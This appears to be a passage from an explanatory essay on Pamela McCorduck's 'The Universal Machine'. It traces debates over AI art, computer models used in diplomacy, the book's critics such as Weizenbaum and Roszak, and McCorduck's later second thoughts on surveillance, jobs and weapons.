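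The Computer History Museum's *Can Computers Create?* describes a heated debate over whether the artist was AARON or Cohen. McCorduck answered that Cohen was a "meta-artist" who had made a work of art that made others. AARON fits "magnifies" better than anything in the mathematics of 2026, because every rule in the program came from Cohen's experience as a painter. Cohen (1995) thanked her for showing that his painting and programming were a single endeavor.

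In a 1982 paper he also made a bolder forecast than any known from her book, that AI would cause a "cultural shock-wave of unprecedented proportions". McCorduck was more careful when Cohen's son Timothy talked with her in 1988 about what computing would do to art, and said she didn't know. Timothy was afraid that a program able to color its own pictures would ruin his father financially, since buyers pay for things that other people cannot have. McCorduck thought collectors could only delay the change.

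Music has since provided a test. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or about 33 million a year. On peak days they made up more than half of all uploads. Yet they drew only 1 to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically generated by software that plays tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent, real listening to AI tracks would be less than half a percent of all streams.

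These figures support Timothy Cohen's fear of a glut, but they don't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so many people never come across them, and the count leaves out songs that musicians made with some help from AI. Scarce work can still sell for a high price. In 2018 Christie's sold a single AI-generated portrait for $432,500.

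The tools have also moved away from Cohen's approach. He told a conference in Utrecht around 1989 that artists who used packaged software, instead of writing their own, were cut off from their tools. Today's generators learn from huge collections of other people's work. McNeil explained in The Yale Review that early image generators sometimes drew a dozen fingers on one hand because they had learned from photographs in which objects hid some of the fingers, and had no specific rule to follow. Cohen, by contrast, had to understand how a body fits together before his program could draw one. Someone who types a request for a song needs no knowledge of music, so the computer has very little of that person's skill to magnify.

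### Politics

McCorduck wrote that the superpowers "might just be able to sit down (with computers) and model together". The Los Angeles Times thought she expected too much of microprocessors, but governments had already tried something close to it a few years earlier, in the United Nations talks on the Law of the Sea.

The talks, which ran from 1973 to 1982, had to decide what mining companies would pay to an international authority for metals from the deep seabed. Developing countries wanted high payments, industrial countries wanted low ones, and nobody had ever run such a mine. In 1978 a group at MIT led by J. D. Nyhart published a computer model of one. It estimated the cost of ships, equipment and processing and the income from nickel, copper and other metals, and then worked out what return a company would earn under a proposed set of payments. The return is the rate *r* at which all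 the yearly surpluses and losses cancel out:

Σ (income − costs − payments) / (1 + *r*)^*t* = 0, added up over every year *t*

Dividing by (1 + *r*)^*t* makes early payments count for more. At a rate of 10%, a $50 million fee due in the tenth year costs a company the same as $19 million due today. A large fee before mining starts can therefore make a project unviable even if it could afford to pay much more later, out of its profits. Delegates could test how a proposal would affect the company's return and the authority's income.

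James Sebenius, who worked with the American delegation, described in *The Computer as Mediator* (1981) how the model helped the two sides move from their opening positions. The model had some credibility because it came from outside the governments and produced results that neither side welcomed. By 1980 the negotiators had agreed on a mix of fixed fees, charges on production and shares of profit.

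The model dealt with money and could not settle who ought to control the seabed. The Reagan administration, the treaty's main opponent, objected to the powers of the new authority and refused to sign in 1982. Metal prices were also lower than expected, and nobody rushed to start mining. A 1994 agreement set aside the detailed payment terms that the delegates had worked out.

American and Soviet scientists did work together on computer models, but as researchers, not negotiators. Vladimir Aleksandrov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, worked with climate modelers in the United States in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He and Georgiy Stenchikov then ran a simplified climate model of American origin on a much slower computer in Moscow. In 1983 they found, as American groups did, that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill whole continents after a nuclear war. Later, more detailed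 models showed milder cooling, and none could predict how much would burn, because that depended on which targets the two sides chose.

Even so, the shared result reached Mikhail Gorbachev, who said in a 2000 interview that models by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to him to act. He had other reasons, including the cost of the arms race, and the treaty he and Reagan signed in 1987 relied on inspectors counting missiles. McCorduck's hope was more realistic than the newspaper allowed. The models gave opponents a common account of the consequences of certain actions, though they still had to argue about what they wanted.

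## What did critics object to, and what did McCorduck later reconsider?

### The reviews of the book

Kirkus Reviews, the first to review *The Universal Machine*, objected more to the writing than to the ideas. It called the style "excessively chatty", especially in the first third, and complained that rhetorical questions and parenthetical digressions slowed the book down. McCorduck had remarked in an early chapter that she could tell the history of AI as an adventure story, and the reviewer wished she had done so. But she wrote informally on purpose. When an anonymous reader of *Machines Who Think* objected to its personal reactions and opinions, McCorduck thought they were the point of a book subtitled *A Personal Inquiry*.

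The Los Angeles Times reviewer objected to the book's substance. He or she thought McCorduck sometimes gave microprocessors "an overly grand role", citing the passage on the superpowers, and called the book "essentially libertarian" because it put individual achievement above cultural legacy. But the same reviewer considered it "the best articulation yet of the humanism behind high-tech". In a September 1986 review of George Johnson's *Machinery of Mind*, Publishers Weekly named *The Universal Machine* alongside Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as a notable book on AI.

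The harshest review appeared in The New York Times. McCorduck writes in her memoir that the reviewer, "a self-declared humanist" who hated computers, "shellacked" the book, though her agent and editors had thought it good. Only her account of this review is available, and it includes none of the reviewer's arguments, so the reviewer may have had the same complaints as Kirkus. Her memory of bad reviews was also imperfect. She recalled that a review of *The Fifth Generation* opened by comparing her and Feigenbaum with Mussolini, Hitler and Pinochet, but the names in the review are Goebbels, Marx, Pinochet and Stalin.

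### Weizenbaum and the Geriatric Robot

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the strongest case against McCorduck's kind of optimism when he reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books in October 1983, two years before *The Universal Machine* came out. He had written Eliza, an early program that conversed like a therapist, and later came to believe that some uses of AI were wrong even if they worked.

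Feigenbaum and McCorduck had warned that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up in "a quaint museum of the intellect", living on the charity of people who understood the revolution. Weizenbaum began by quoting this warning without its reference to the computer and asking who might have said it. He suggested Goebbels, at the Berlin book burning of 1933. The comparison was unfair to two people who had written a book about computers. But the passage urged readers to join the winning side because it would win, which doesn't show that the side is right.

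Weizenbaum's main objection concerned human contact. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed an old person and, best of all, listen to the same stories over and over without getting bored. They had also described a mechanical doctor, and a newspaper that learned its reader's tastes by watching what made the reader laugh or fume. Weizenbaum argued that the robot would lie to old people by telling them it enjoyed their stories. He accepted that many patients and schoolchildren preferred computers to doctors and teachers. But he wanted to find out first what had gone wrong between the people, and he thought bringing in a machine would let everyone avoid that question.

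Weizenbaum also noticed that the book promised "other compelling reasons" besides defense for a large American AI program but gave none in its last forty pages. The Defense Department's research agency had spent about $500 million on computer research. Weizenbaum wanted students to know that their work in AI laboratories would most likely end up in weapons.

The magazine printed an exchange of letters between Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum that December. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the robot was "an obvious sendup" and offered to build Weizenbaum an expert system for recognizing jokes. For their one serious argument, they repeated his quiz with "reading and writing" in place of the computer. They pointed out that much of the world's wickedness depends on the written word, and that readers could decide whether to give it up. This shows that the harm a technology makes possible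 isn't enough to condemn it, but it doesn't show that the benefits of computers will outweigh the harm. Weizenbaum answered that somebody would build the robot, and that it fitted the world described in the rest of the book, so calling it a joke didn't help.

The memoir partly supports both sides. McCorduck recalls adding the robot because the manuscript was getting too technical. Her friend Hortense Calisher, a novelist in her seventies, found it hilarious. Feigenbaum had doubts and an editor cut it, but McCorduck put it back. But the Japanese did hope AI would help them care for an aging population, and elsewhere in the memoir she calls the robot a proposal that AI "do something useful". Other people took it seriously too. The organizers of a Japanese conference on robotic help for the aged invited her, and a German magazine called to ask who was writing the software.

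About twenty years later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested Pearl, a four-foot robot on wheels that reminded people in nursing homes to take their medicine. At the University of Southern California, Maja Matarić developed robots that coach stroke patients through tedious exercises and suggest a break when their sensors show that a patient is about to give up. These machines did much less than the one in the book, but Weizenbaum was right that people would try to build it.

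By 2019 McCorduck was defending such robots in earnest. She argued that no economy could supply one-to-one human care for all its old and chronically ill people. She compared the problem to the telephone system of the 1950s, when growing demand would have put half the population to work at switchboards if engineers hadn't automated them. She also suspected that critics who wanted a person to provide the care meant a woman.

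McCorduck had the better case on how many carers a country needs and can afford, which is a question of fact. But a shortage of nurses can't settle whether it wrongs an old man to give him a machine that pretends to enjoy his stories, because that is a question of values. Yershov's experience with the Doctor program makes that question harder. He confided in the program although he knew what it was, so a machine may be able to comfort people without deceiving them.

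Feigenbaum and McCorduck's letter ignored two of Weizenbaum's other charges, both about facts. They had written that the last work published by John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer design, was a long argument that computers would never exhibit intelligence. Weizenbaum said he knew of no such argument and that von Neumann's last published work was about understanding the nervous system.

They had also written that computers produce information. Weizenbaum replied that computers usually lose it. A machine that adds 2 and 5 gets 7, but nobody can work back from 7 to the original numbers. Information theory supports him. If a machine takes an input *X* and computes *f*(*X*) from it, then

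*H*(*f*(*X*)) ≤ *H*(*X*)

where *H* measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a value before seeing it. A pair of digits picked at random carries about 6.6 bits, and their sum only about 4.0.

But this measure leaves out the work of getting from the input to the output. A proof adds no information to its axioms by this measure, yet mathematicians don't know the theorem is true until somebody finds the proof. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's larger claim was that machines would take over the production of new knowledge from people, and Weizenbaum asked how they could justify it. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are a good answer, though nobody could have given it in 1983.

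### Roszak and the glamour of information

Theodore Roszak published *The Cult of Information* in May 1986. According to Kirkus Reviews, he asked how counting, sorting and filing, once the work of drudges like Dickens's Bob Cratchit, had become so glamorous. He also argued that a liberal education rests on "master ideas" based on no information at all, such as "Jesus died for our sins". If Roszak was right, storing and sorting more information does little for the most important part of thinking, and McCorduck's publisher was wrong to claim that the computer "magnifies" intelligence.

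The Kirkus reviewer was not convinced by Roszak, objecting that Christians learned that Jesus died for their sins from a written text, which is a source of information, and that colleges have libraries as well as classrooms. The reviewer also noted that Roszak had written his book on a word processor. The reviewer thought Roszak knew perfectly well that his own machine was only a drudge, but didn't trust other people to see it.

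McCorduck is not known to have replied to Roszak, but other enthusiasts did. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, wrote a review in May 1986, now in the online archive SAILDART. He agreed that people exaggerated when they talked about computer literacy and the "information society", but he saw "merely a bunch of fads" rather than a cult. A columnist in the magazine Compute! also disliked the hype, but argued that technology is "inherently neutral", like a fountain pen.

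McCorduck couldn't have used that defense without contradicting herself. If the computer is a vehicle for changing behavior, as she wrote, it is not neutral. On this point she was closer to Roszak than to the columnist. She and Roszak disagreed mostly about whether the changes were good, which depends on values as well as evidence.

### The two cultures as an explanation

McCorduck blamed much of the hostility on the split between the two cultures. In the memoir, she asks whether she had ignored real fear among humanists and decides she hadn't. They were an aristocracy, she writes, "sublimely self-assured in their faith". She traces their confidence to the British class system, which had put literature at the top of the university and treated engineering as a kind of shopkeeping. The physicist I. I. Rabi told her that his older colleagues never accepted quantum physics and he had to wait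 for them to die. Her husband advised her to do the same with the editors who turned down her ideas.

This explanation fits the lunch at Columbia but not her most formidable critic, since Weizenbaum was a computer scientist. He also said that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years. Two AI researchers also attacked Feigenbaum, in his absence, at a dinner in Washington in April 1983. One of them, Harry Pople, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, accused him of raising hopes for expert systems that nobody could meet. McCorduck put this down to professional jealousy. Yet by March 1987, while interviewing companies for a book on expert systems, she was asking in her journal why she couldn't get excited about the systems. In the memoir she describes them as fragile and difficult to maintain.

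McCorduck tended to explain her critics' motives rather than answer their objections. In *Machines Who Think* she had suggested that Weizenbaum turned to ethics because his research had failed. In the memoir she reports wondering whether he was obsessed with the Holocaust because he had not lived through it. Even if she was right about his motives, they don't affect whether his warnings were sound.

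### What she reconsidered

One of those warnings was that AI could help bring about another Holocaust. McCorduck had countered that the most repressive states of the time, China and the Soviet Union, relied on "ballpoint pens and the gun". Those examples showed that a tyranny could manage without computers, but not that computers wouldn't make it worse. In 2019 she conceded that Weizenbaum had proved "prophetic" about companies and governments using AI to track people. One of her main examples was China, which she had earlier cited as a state that didn't need computers to repress people. She overstated the case by writing that every Chinese citizen received a score that determined access to loans, jobs and foreign travel. China had no such universal score, but its government did use AI widely for surveillance.

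She still described this tracking as "a human failure, enabled by, but not the fault of, AI". That is hard to reconcile with her 1985 thesis, because if the computer is partly responsible for changing behavior for the better, it should also be considered partly responsible for making spying easier.

Near the beginning of the memoir she says that she reached a "relatively serene and optimistic understanding, along with some grave misgivings". One of these misgivings affected her own medical care. Doctors had diagnosed a condition but could not suggest a cure, and a Silicon Valley firm claimed that it could look for one by reading millions of scientific papers. She considered sending the firm her medical records but decided against it because she no longer trusted Silicon Valley. In 1985 she had asked how far computers should replace doctors' consultations with one another, but her concern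 now was who would hold her data.

She also worried about lost jobs and was sympathetic to a proposal by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that governments use the wealth AI creates to pay people for care work, community service and education. That position was hardly libertarian, the label the Los Angeles Times had used. She was torn about weapons, an issue Weizenbaum had raised in 1983. She shared the revulsion of Google employees who protested against military work, but she had been born in England during the Blitz and wrote that she could not be a pacifist.

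She had less patience with people who feared that machines would take over. In *Panic and Privilege*, an excerpt from the memoir, McCorduck (2020) again explained the critics by their social position, writing that the privileged white men who raised the alarm had "always been the smartest one on the block" and felt threatened by something that might be smarter. Yet in the same chapter she raises practical dangers herself, asking who could find the faulty part of an autonomous car's millions of lines of code, and who would get a warning when a system had learned something harmful. Elsewhere in the memoir she calls the destruction of humanity by AI possible but unlikely, and says her greatest worry is "what we aren't smart enough even to imagine".

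McCorduck remained an optimist. She believed that the benefits of the information revolution would outweigh its harms, as she thought they had in the agricultural, industrial and scientific revolutions. But the people harmed by those earlier revolutions were often not the ones who benefited, which makes the precedents less reassuring. She also argued that no country could stop AI by itself, and that privileged people had no right to block research that might bring knowledge and ease to everyone else. She complained that the companies had often squandered the opportunity on "relative trivialities".

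She also came to regret not calling attention sooner to the ways people could misuse AI, though she had been warned early. In 1983, she and Feigenbaum imagined a newspaper that would detect what made its reader angry and list groups organized for or against it. Weizenbaum remarked in The New York Review of Books that such a system could help the police just as easily.
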